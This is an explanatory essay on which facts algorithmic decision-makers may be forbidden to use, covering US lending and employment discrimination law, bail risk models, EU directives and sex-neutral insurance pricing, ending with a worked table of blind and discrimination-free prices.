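# Which facts an AI should be forbidden to use when allocating harm

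## What it means to forbid a decision-maker a fact

A bank in the United States that is deciding on a loan may not consider the applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. It may consider income, debts, credit history and almost anything else it can find out. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules for consumer lending, sets out this ban in *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of Regulation B. The ban does not determine whom the bank should accept. A bank can comply whether it turns down nine applicants in ten or none, provided it does not consider the listed traits.

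A ban like this is an input restriction, a rule that forbids a decision-maker to use a given fact, whatever decision results. An outcome rule instead governs how decisions turn out across people or groups, regardless of the facts used to make them. For example, it might require a hospital to treat two groups of patients at equal rates. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of algorithms that screen job applicants, compares one policy of each kind. The first hides race, gender and ethnicity from the algorithm, while the second lets the algorithm use them but imposes a quota on whom it selects.

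Lending is a fairly mild case of allocating harm, which means deciding who bears a loss or risk that someone must bear. A hospital with too few ventilators denies them to some patients. An insurer charges some drivers more than others, a judge detains some defendants before trial, and the software in a car that cannot stop in time may steer toward one person and away from another. Input restrictions exist in all these areas. For instance, European insurers may not price by sex, and German law bars driverless cars from weighing people by personal characteristics.

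Protected characteristics are traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law singles out for input restrictions. Some restrictions also cover facts that look trivial. Regulation B lets a lender consider whether an applicant's home has a telephone, but not whether the directory has a listing in the applicant's name, presumably because directories tended to list a household under the husband. Without that ban, the listing would be a proxy, meaning a permitted fact that carries information about a forbidden one and can stand in for it. The usual example of a proxy is neighborhood, which can stand in for race.

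A statistical model that makes the decision or advises on it is called blind if it does not receive the forbidden fact as an input, and aware if it receives the fact and may use it.

### One cut-off or two

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients each and treats everyone whose estimated chance of survival meets the same cut-off. Sixty patients in the first group meet it, and 30 in the second do. The hospital never looks at which group a patient belongs to, so it satisfies an input restriction on group membership, but it treats 60% of the first group and 30% of the second.

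Suppose an outcome rule now requires both groups to have the same treatment rate. The hospital still has room for 90 patients, so it must take 45 from each group. It raises the cut-off for the first group, excluding 15 patients who used to clear it, and lowers the cut-off for the second to admit 15 more. If two patients have the same estimated chance of survival, somewhere between the new cut-offs, the one from the second group gets treatment and the one from the first does not. Only their group determines who is treated, so the hospital cannot run the policy without knowing it.

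Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the formal version of the input restriction that this policy breaks. Write *x* for everything the decision-maker can see about a person, and split it into a protected part *x*ₚ and an unprotected part *x*ᵤ. Write *d*(*x*) for the decision. The restriction, which they call anti-classification, is then

*d*(*x*) = *d*(*x*′) for all *x*, *x*′ such that *x*ᵤ = *x*′ᵤ.

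The condition is that any two people who are alike in every unprotected respect get the same decision. The single cut-off meets this condition as long as nobody used group membership to estimate the survival chances, but the pair of cut-offs fails it.

The hospital could satisfy both rules at once by treating everyone or no one. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) mention these trivial solutions in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* A lottery would also work, at least on average, but a lottery for 90 places among all 200 patients would pick only about 40 who clear the original cut-off, compared with 75 under the two separate cut-offs. Lipton and colleagues prove that, among all rules that select two groups at equal rates, the most accurate one ranks people by their estimated chances and applies a different cut-off to each group. So the rules conflict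 when the groups differ in what the hospital selects for, and the hospital still wants to select for it as well as it can.

That is also a reason to doubt that fairness always requires equal rates. Computer scientists call the equal-rates rule demographic parity, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) contains a simple objection to it. If survival differs between the groups, demographic parity forbids the hospital to follow even a perfect predictor, one that picks out exactly the patients who would survive.

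Outcome rules in actual law are usually looser than this. American disparate impact doctrine, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, prohibits only unjustified differences between groups, and a hospital might well justify 60% and 30% by pointing to survival. Even a loose outcome rule adds something to an input restriction, though. Regulation B, an American credit regulation, used to combine the two, but in April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule under which it no longer treats disparate impact as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statute behind Regulation B, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The ban on considering race or sex remains. The change may not last. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to undo it, according to Rouzer (2026),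 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them along with the Legal Defense Fund.

### Four things a restriction may forbid

A ban on using a fact might forbid collecting it, giving it to the model, letting it change the decision, or using a proxy for it. A decision-maker can obey one of these bans while violating another.

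The earliest point at which a rule can bar a fact is when it is collected. A lender that never learns an applicant's race cannot act on it directly, and the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking. But a lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, and for certain loans against the applicant's home it must ask so that regulators can monitor it, even though it may not use the answer in its lending decision. Without records of race, it is hard to find out whether decisions go against one race more than another. Lenders may also learn something about a forbidden fact indirectly. For example, a lender that may not ask about marital status may still ask whether the applicant pays alimony.

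If the lender has the fact on file but withholds it from the model, the model is blind. But developers can give a model a fact either while training it on past cases or when it decides a new one. Lipton and colleagues examine methods that use the protected characteristic in training and remove it afterwards. In their simulated hiring data, employers had hired purely on work experience, of which men had about 11 years on average and women about 5. The researchers trained a model to bring the two hiring rates close together without using anyone's sex at the moment of decision. Its decisions depended partly on hair length. Some short-haired women lost jobs that a model using experience alone would have given them, and some long-haired men gained jobs. That model is blind by the usual definition, which suggests the definition does not capture everything people want from blindness.

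A fact can also be withheld in part. *Algorithm Design* (2021) analyzes a policymaker who cannot choose the algorithm but can control its inputs, either by banning one or by coarsening it, as when a model receives an age band instead of a date of birth. In the paper's example, a healthcare provider wants as many correct diagnoses as possible, while the policymaker also wants accuracy to be similar across social groups. Regulators are often in this position, which helps explain why input restrictions are popular, since they do not require the regulator to build anything.

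A restriction may instead let the model have a fact but limit how that fact can affect the decision. Under Regulation B, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as a variable, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. The same lender faces a stricter rule when a loan officer decides by judgment. The officer may not reject someone for being 60, but may consider how many years remain until retirement when assessing whether the applicant's income will last as long as the loan.

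The anti-classification formula belongs here too, because it restricts the model's decisions without specifying what information the model receives. An aware model, which receives the protected trait, can meet the condition if the trait never changes its decisions. A blind model meets it automatically because changing only the trait doesn't change the model's inputs.

That makes the formula easy to satisfy, which is a problem when other facts serve as proxies for the forbidden one. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) calls essentially the same condition "functional blindness" and judges it weak, since a decision can still depend on the protected trait through other facts. A regulator who wants to prevent this has at least two options beyond excluding the trait itself, both discussed in Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* (2022). One is to exclude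 the proxies as well, which requires someone to define what counts as a proxy and then find them all. The other is to restrict the model to an approved list of variables. Gillis, a law professor writing about credit, thinks both are mistakes. She argues that excluding many inputs can entrench the existing distribution of credit, because it discards information that might have shown a previously excluded borrower to be a good risk. She would have regulators test outcomes instead.

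The CFPB takes a narrower view of proxies. Under its current commentary, a neutral-looking criterion that works as a proxy breaks the law only if someone designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. That standard fits a loan officer who picks out certain neighborhoods to avoid Black applicants, but much less well a lender who trains a model solely to predict default and ends up with one that relies on neighborhood in much the same way.

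### Written rules and learned models

The hospital's cut-off is a written rule that sets out which facts count and how to combine them. Anyone can read it to check whether it relies on age, though not whether the staff follow it. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, discuss lawsuits over mortgage brokers who instead had discretion to set the final interest and fees on a loan. The brokers met customers face to face, so nobody could rule out that race had played a part, and the brokers themselves might not have known whether it had.

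Developers build a learned model differently. They collect many past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that were repaid or defaulted on, and run a program that searches for the combination of available facts that best predicts the outcome. The developers choose the goal and the data, but the search determines how much facts such as income and job tenure count. The developers can say which facts they supplied, but nobody lists the ones the finished model relies on, and for a complex model there may be no short list to write.

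This is partly an improvement on the broker. If the developers leave race out of the data, they can prove that race itself does not enter the calculation, as Gillis and Spiess grant. No human decision-maker can guarantee that. But the guarantee covers only the named fact. A model with many other facts can often reconstruct the missing one from combinations of them, even if no one intends it to.

Reading a model to see which variables it uses is of limited help. Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same population of simulated loan data, modeled on real mortgage applications from the Boston area. On each sample they ran a lasso, a fairly simple method that keeps some variables and drops the others, with more than eighty to choose from. A few variables appeared consistently, but otherwise the selection changed from sample to sample with little visible pattern. Yet in the samples they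 compared, the spread of predicted default risk within each racial group looked much the same. An inspector who judged these models by their lists of variables would have reached different conclusions about models with similar predictions for each group. A model that works from photographs or free text doesn't produce such a list, and it has no "age" column to delete because the information about age is in the photograph or text itself.

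Restricting the facts a learned system may use leaves three questions open. The first is which facts to rule out. Even a single regulation can bar a loan officer from considering age but allow a scoring formula to use it. The second is why using those facts is wrong. The answer affects whether using a proxy is as bad as using the fact it stands in for. The third is how to check compliance when the system's own developers may not know what it relies on.

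## Discrimination law: using a trait and affecting a group

Discrimination law has two main tests, which roughly match the two kinds of rule. Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, so a ban on it works as an input restriction. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a neutral-looking rule that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A ban on this is a loose outcome rule. American courts developed both tests mainly in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

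### Disparate treatment

Employers who discriminate rarely admit it, so American courts let a claimant prove discrimination in stages. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a job applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified, and that the employer turned her down and kept looking for candidates. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her. She can still win by persuading the court that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

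If the employer openly sorts people by the trait, the claimant can skip these stages, and good intentions are not a defense. In *International Union v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they could prove they were infertile, to protect any children they might conceive. The Supreme Court held that this was still disparate treatment. The main defense is that the job really requires a particular sex, religion or national origin (a "bona fide occupational qualification"). This defense is narrow and never applies to race.

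An employer who gives a hiring model the applicants' sex is openly sorting by sex, even if the aim is only to improve predictions. If the model never receives the trait, a claimant would instead have to show that someone chose the inputs, or the outcome the model predicts, in order to disadvantage her group. Most developers only want good predictions, so her claim will usually fail, even if the model has reconstructed the trait from other facts.

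### Disparate impact

The second test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, the company employed Black workers at its power station in Draper, North Carolina, only in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the station. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new hires in the other departments to have a high school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Yet white employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were doing the work well.

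The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place. But it ruled for the workers because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company had never shown that the diploma or the tests were related to ability to do the job.

Congress wrote a version of this test into Title VII in 1991. The claimant identifies a specific practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it causes a disparity. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant still wins if she identifies an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. None of these steps depends on what the employer knew or intended, so it doesn't matter that a model never received the trait. If a model that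 doesn't use race rejects Black applicants at a far higher rate than others, the employer must show that it predicts something the job requires. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying another model that predicts equally well and rejects fewer Black applicants, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

The same 1991 law rules out the most obvious remedy by barring employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. The hospital's pair of cut-offs would therefore be illegal in hiring. Employers may replace the test, but only within limits. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates scored high enough for promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost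 an impact suit. The Court did allow employers to consider racial effects while designing a test, which gives developers a reason to compare models before using any of them on real applicants.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court interpreted the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, as prohibiting only purposeful discrimination. Liability for a disparate impact alone therefore exists only where a statute or regulation creates it.

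### A trait used for accuracy

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was more sympathetic to accuracy as a reason for using a trait. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes sex into account when estimating the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that the judge's use of these scores violated his due process right not to be sentenced on the basis of sex.

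The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used sex because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The state argued that it assessed everyone the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court found that this disagreement didn't matter, according to the opinion reproduced on FindLaw. Both parties seemed to accept that men reoffend more on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignored this "will misclassify" both men and women. It concluded that using sex for accuracy served both defendants and the justice system and had no discriminatory purpose.

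The court also held that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. This is the weaker part of the ruling. The judge had cited the risk tools as one reason for refusing probation, so whatever sex contributed to the scores also contributed to the sentence. Loomis could not show how large that contribution was without information that Northpointe would not release.

*Loomis* also leaves open whether a state may use sex this way under the Equal Protection Clause, because Loomis did not bring that claim. That claim might have gone better for him. He cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma had statistics showing that police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving and only 0.18% of women, but the Court thought it unfair to restrict all young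 men because of the 2%. A court might distinguish the two cases, because a risk score differentiates between people more finely than a ban on beer sales does, and sex is only one of its inputs.

Courts treat race differently, applying "strict scrutiny" to government racial classifications, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) surveyed the commonly used risk tools in American criminal justice and found that all of them excluded race.

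### Classification or subordination

Lawyers disagree about what the Equal Protection Clause is for. On the anti-classification reading, sorting people by race is itself wrong, because the Constitution protects individuals and entitles each to a decision that does not depend on group membership. On the anti-subordination reading, which Yang and Dobbie trace to a 1976 article by the legal scholar Owen Fiss, the wrong is keeping a disadvantaged group down. Racial classifications are then acceptable unless they do this, and neutral rules that do it are suspect.

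Suppose that police in some city arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct. An aware bail model, which uses race, might give less weight to a Black defendant's past arrests because they are weaker evidence of risk. Fewer Black defendants would then wait for trial in jail. The model is presumptively unlawful under the anti-classification reading, since two defendants with identical records get different scores because of race. The anti-subordination reading permits it and instead requires a justification for the blind model, which counts every arrest equally.

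Both readings have awkward consequences. Under anti-classification, a model that corrects for biased policing is as suspect as one that adds to the bias. Anti-subordination requires judges to decide which groups count as subordinated, and for how long, and it offers less protection to a white defendant who would have been released if he were Black.

The Supreme Court moved firmly toward anti-classification in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended the use of race as a "plus factor" in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". He found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and that their programs had no logical end point. He also reasoned that favoring some applicants disadvantages others because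 places are limited. That argument fits bail less well, because a court can release one defendant without detaining another.

Under the ruling, a university may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected her life, if it credits her for something like courage or determination and not for her race. Roberts warned, though, that universities may not use essays to restore indirectly the admissions system the Court had struck down. An admissions officer may be able to separate an applicant's courage from her race, but it is hard to see how a model trained on essays would do so.

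### Yang and Dobbie's case against exclusion

Yang and Dobbie accept that nobody should get a higher risk score because of race, but argue that excluding race from the model is a bad way to prevent it. In their invented example of 100 defendants, half Black and half white, being Black and having a criminal record each go with a higher chance of missing court. A model given both facts adds 54 percentage points of risk for a record. Without race, it adds 71 points, because a defendant with a record is also probably Black. White defendants with a record get the extra 17 points too, but Black defendants have records more often. Also excluding everything correlated with race would solve this, but every common input in New York City's pretrial data was correlated with race, so almost nothing would be left to base a prediction on.

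Yang and Dobbie propose two alternatives. The first trains the model with race included, so that a record gets its proper weight of 54 points, and then scores every defendant as if he had the population's average value for race. The second trains the model on white defendants only and applies it to everyone, which may help if arrest records are a less reliable guide to Black defendants' conduct than to white defendants'. Both satisfy the anti-classification formula, because two people who differ only in race get the same score. Yang and Dobbie estimate that either would have substantially cut the number of Black defendants detained in New York, compared with commonly used kinds of model.

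They argue that using race in training is not the kind of classification that triggers strict scrutiny. The census records race, police circulate descriptions of suspects that mention it, and legislators know the racial makeup of the districts they draw, but none of these practices automatically triggers strict scrutiny. They argue that the Constitution forbids treating individuals differently by race, and that their models use race in training to prevent that. They think the models also satisfy the anti-subordination reading, since the models remove a harm to a disadvantaged group.

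The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz had already objected that such a method "explicitly discriminates", since it processes people's race to change the results. Yang and Dobbie reply that no individual's score depends on his own race. *Students for Fair Admissions*, decided later, makes their position harder to defend. It doesn't settle the point, because Harvard considered each applicant's race when deciding whom to admit, while these models score people without using their race. A developer who picks a training method because it lowers Black defendants' scores would still take a real legal risk.

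The first of Yang and Dobbie's models can also be criticized as inaccurate. The coefficients in the invented example imply that about 20% of white defendants and 80% of Black defendants miss court. The ordinary blind model predicts averages of 32% and 67%, while Yang and Dobbie's predicts 37% and 64%, which is further off for both groups. The reasoning in *Loomis* would favor the opposite correction, giving the model the trait and letting it affect the predictions. Someone who reads the clause as opposing subordination may object instead that a gap of 27 points remains between the groups' predictions. Yang and Dobbie regard that gap as warranted because it comes from differences in records, but they admit they know of no systematic way to correct records that biased policing has distorted.

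When Yang and Dobbie wrote, they knew of nobody using either method in practice. They attributed this to the belief that the law forbids any use of race.

### The federal retreat from impact liability

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the order's practical instructions concerned enforcement and agency regulations.

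The impact rules were easiest to remove under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. The Supreme Court reads its text as banning only intentional discrimination, and the impact rules were in agency regulations. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private citizens have been unable to sue under those regulations, so once an agency repeals its rule, nobody else can bring the claim. The Justice Department repealed its rule in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department followed in June 2026. The Education Department did the same in July, according to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), which adds that the standard had mattered most for school discipline. The health department has also issued a final rule,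 described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

Title VII is harder to change, because Congress put the impact test in the statute. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. It argued that they pressure employers to make decisions by race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, quotes the office's alternative, under which impact liability covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office would also presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. This position is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the workers won without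 proving intent, although the date Duke Power introduced its tests might have raised a strong suspicion of it.

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and workers can still sue. Meanwhile, the EEOC has been withdrawing its own guidance. Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants by criminal record.

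The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains the agency's change to Regulation B, which covers lending. The Supreme Court allows impact claims under a statute whose text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and the agency found no such language in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide to the act, but the agency gave the text more weight. It also worried that lenders who fear impact claims will consider race when designing their policies. However, checking a policy's effects differs from using race to decide an individual's application.

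The same rule restricts lenders' use of traits such as race to help people borrow. Regulation B used to let for-profit lenders make race or sex a condition of eligibility for special credit programs, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. These lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex in this way.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations had sued in May, separately from the groups that sued in October, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the parties can file written arguments until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

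Impact liability still exists in American law under Title VII, the Fair Housing Act (where the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015), and some state laws. But the revised federal rule now does little more than restrict the inputs a credit card issuer can use. If the issuer's model never receives race and nobody meant to use a proxy, the rule gives a rejected applicant almost no recourse, even if another model would have predicted default equally well with a smaller racial gap. Lenders also have less legal reason to look for such a model. Two of the plaintiffs in the May lawsuit, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that help lenders look for these alternatives.

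The law therefore has to rely more on the input restriction. Yet in Gillis and Spiess's simulations, forbidding inputs could even widen price gaps between groups.

### European law

European Union directives use the same two tests, with some differences that matter for learned models. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of the trait. Having a good reason is not a general defense, though the directives make exceptions for genuine job requirements and broader ones for age. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

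European judges also find direct discrimination in some cases where the decision-maker never names the trait. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant, and that she did not have to prove the employer was at fault. A model that marked down pregnant applicants would presumably be discriminating directly for the same reason, even if it had no data on applicants' sex. Most proxies track a trait less closely than pregnancy tracks sex. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company, citing tampering, had mounted its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at about 1.7 meters elsewhere. The Court held that this was direct discrimination if ethnicity had motivated the policy, and otherwise indirect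 discrimination that the company had to justify.

A blind model that relies on neighborhood would probably fall under the rules on indirect discrimination. Its user would have to show that the model serves a legitimate aim and that no less harmful means would do. This test is much like the one in *Griggs*, and the EU has not retreated from it. However, its scope depends on the trait. The directives on race and sex also cover many goods and services, while the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work and training.

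The EU takes a middle position on aware models that help a disadvantaged group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in departments where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because officials had to consider each man's circumstances and could decide in his favor. A model that added a fixed bonus for women and made the final decision itself would look more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

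European law also handles secrecy differently. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements under criteria its workers could not identify, and women earned about 7% less than men on average. The Court held that if a pay system is that opaque and a woman shows such a gap across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Loomis could not see how COMPAS worked either, but the burden of proof stayed with him.

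## Insurance: setting a price without a forbidden trait

In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted accuracy as a reason for letting a sentencing tool use a defendant's sex. Insurers can make a stronger version of this argument, because they lose money when they predict their customers' costs badly.

The traditional benchmark for a price, according to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), is actuarial fairness. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the claims the insurer expects to pay for that customer. (Real premiums also cover expenses and profit.) American states apply a similar standard in their insurance codes, which forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates. Regulators have usually read the phrase as a ban on charging different prices for the same risk. Under that reading, an insurer may charge men more if they cost more to insure,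 unless the state has specifically banned pricing by sex.

Competition pushes insurers the same way. Suppose men cost an insurer 200 a year on average and women 100, and it charges everyone 150. A rival that charges women 110 will take most of them, leaving the first insurer with mostly men, who pay 150 and cost 200. Even without a rival, some women may decide 150 is too much and go uninsured. The average cost of the remaining customers then rises, the insurer raises its price, and more of the cheaper customers leave. Economists call this adverse selection.

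The consultancy Oxera adds a second argument in *'Equality' in insurance pricing* (2013). If everyone pays the same premium, insuring a fast car becomes cheaper, and some drivers may take more risks. That is a good reason to price by car but a poor one to price by sex, since a higher premium gives a man no way to lower his risk.

### Why courts banned an accurate predictor

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power used to require female employees to pay about 15% more into the pension fund than men on the same wage, because women live longer on average and so collect a pension for more years. Nobody disputed the mortality figures, but in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that the practice was disparate treatment under Title VII. The Court reasoned that the statute protects individuals, and that many women who paid the higher contributions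 would die younger than the average man and never collect the longer pension.

Taken alone, that reasoning would rule out most insurance, because a careful 19-year-old also pays for the accidents of reckless ones, and no insurer can know in advance which individual will crash or die early. The Court accepted that better risks always subsidize worse ones within a group, but answered that Congress had singled out sex, along with race. The majority pointed out that actuaries could find racial differences in life expectancy too, and it did not think Title VII would allow an employer to base take-home pay on those.

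*Manhart* applies to employers, and in 1983 the Court extended it to the monthly payments workers receive from employers' pension plans. It does not apply to insurers selling on the open market. The Court said an employer could give each retiree an equal sum to buy an annuity there, and most states still let private insurers price by sex.

The European Union went further. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women, but let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor. The consumer organization Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exemption. On March 1, 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) struck down the exemption, effective December 21, 2012. Its reasoning was narrower than that in *Manhart*. The court found that an exemption with no end date worked against the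 directive's purpose of equal treatment.

Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had argued more broadly that insurers used sex as a substitute for differences in behavior that were harder to measure, and that being easy to record was not a good enough reason to use it. Many Europeans seem to share her unease. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) cites a survey in five countries in which respondents found sex and age the least acceptable of the factors insurers use.

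The directive allows insurers to know a customer's sex, but using it in their calculations must not lead to differences in individuals' premiums or benefits (European Commission, 2011). Insurers may still use sex to estimate total claims, set reserves and target advertising, according to HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies Post Implementation Review* (2019). They may also use factors correlated with sex, such as engine power, "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". Aseervatham and colleagues point out that the Commission's guidelines give no numerical test for this.

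Congress limited health insurers' use of genetic information for a different reason, which was to let people take genetic tests and join research without worrying about their insurance. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using test results or family history to decide whom to cover or what to charge. The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where adverse selection is a greater danger. A woman who learns that she carries a gene for early dementia could buy a large long-term care policy while she is still well. If the insurer were not allowed to ask about the gene, it would charge her the ordinary price. Florida nevertheless extended the ban to life, disability and long-term care insurance in 2020.

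### Prices after Test-Achats

Before the ban, sex made little difference to what most German drivers paid. Aseervatham and colleagues analyzed about 37,700 policies in force at one German car insurer in 2011. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than women who were similar in other respects, such as car type and mileage. Between ages 26 and 65, men's and women's premiums differed by at most €10, and women in their early seventies paid €37 more than comparable men. A ban therefore stood to help young men and older women.

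Oxera collected the three cheapest quotes for a typical customer from price comparison websites just before and just after the ban. Young women's car insurance became more expensive in Germany, Italy and the UK. The UK average still fell, because quotes for young men fell by more than quotes for young women rose. Women had also paid less for term life insurance, and the new single price was close to the old male price because most customers were men. Insurers kept selling all these products to both sexes. But the quotes covered a single customer profile over a few weeks, and insurers' associations had paid for Oxera's earlier reports on the ban.

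Women, by contrast, gained on pension annuities, which had paid them less per year because they live longer on average. For a £50,000 annuity at age 65, women's yearly income rose from £2,542 to £2,617, while men's fell from £2,690 to the same amount, according to Moneyfacts data reported by Bdaily (2013). The new rate is almost exactly halfway between the old ones, which is slightly odd because men had been about 70% of annuity buyers at one large insurer, according to Aviva's *The surprising effect of the EU Gender directive on annuity sales* (2013). An average weighted by those shares would be about £2,646. Insurers may have kept a margin in case fewer men bought annuities in future, since Aviva had seen men rush to retire before the deadline to get the old rates.

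Over a longer period, the ban's effect on young women looks small, but a general fall in premiums could have hidden a large one. Newcastle University (2016) describes how the comparison site GoCompare examined 7 million British car insurance quotes from the year after November 2012. The average premium fell by £146, and only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. The Treasury had forecast increases of up to 25% for young women. Nobody knows how far their premiums would have fallen without the ban. The Treasury's 2019 review relied mostly on interviews with the industry and could not isolate the ban's effect on prices, but it recommended keeping the rule.

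Insurers had meanwhile found other ways to measure risk, especially telematics, devices in the car that record speed, braking and the hours someone drives. Oxera expected telematics to restore part of the price gap between young men and young women, since young men would still drive more dangerously on average, but also to let a careful young man get a lower price.

Occupation may also have restored some of the price gap between men and women. In 2015 the economist Stephen McDonald found that British men under 50 still paid more than women, according to *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016). Civil engineers, who are mostly men, paid 13% more than average, and dental nurses, who are mostly women, paid 10% less. Average prices for each job can't show whether insurers were using occupation as a proxy for sex or engineers really have more accidents because they drive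 to building sites.

### Three prices for the same driver

To decide whether occupation works as a proxy, we need to define the price without the proxy effect. Suppose *Y* is a customer's claims cost, *X* is the permitted facts about her and *D* is the forbidden trait. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) starts from the best-estimate price, E[*Y* | *X*, *D*], which is the expected cost given everything the insurer knows. This is the most accurate price available, but it generally discriminates directly.

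The blind price, E[*Y* | *X*], leaves *D* out. It equals an average of the best-estimate prices:

E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] = Σ_d E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *D* = *d*] · P(*D* = *d* | *X* = *x*).

The last term is the probability that someone with the permitted facts *x* has the trait *d*. A blind model never calculates this probability explicitly, but it sets prices as if the insurer had guessed each customer's sex from their car and charged accordingly.

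Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich replace that probability with a weight *w*(*d*) that is the same for every *x*:

discrimination-free price(*x*) = Σ_d E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *D* = *d*] · *w*(*d*).

The weights add up to one. They do not depend on the car, so the car no longer affects the price by indicating the driver's sex.

Suppose men cost the insurer 200 a year and women 100, whatever they drive. Men make up 80% of sports-car drivers and 20% of family-car drivers.

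| | Sports car | Family car |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate price for a man | 200 | 200 |
| Best-estimate price for a woman | 100 | 100 |
| Blind price | 180 | 120 |
| Discrimination-free price, equal weights | 150 | 150 |

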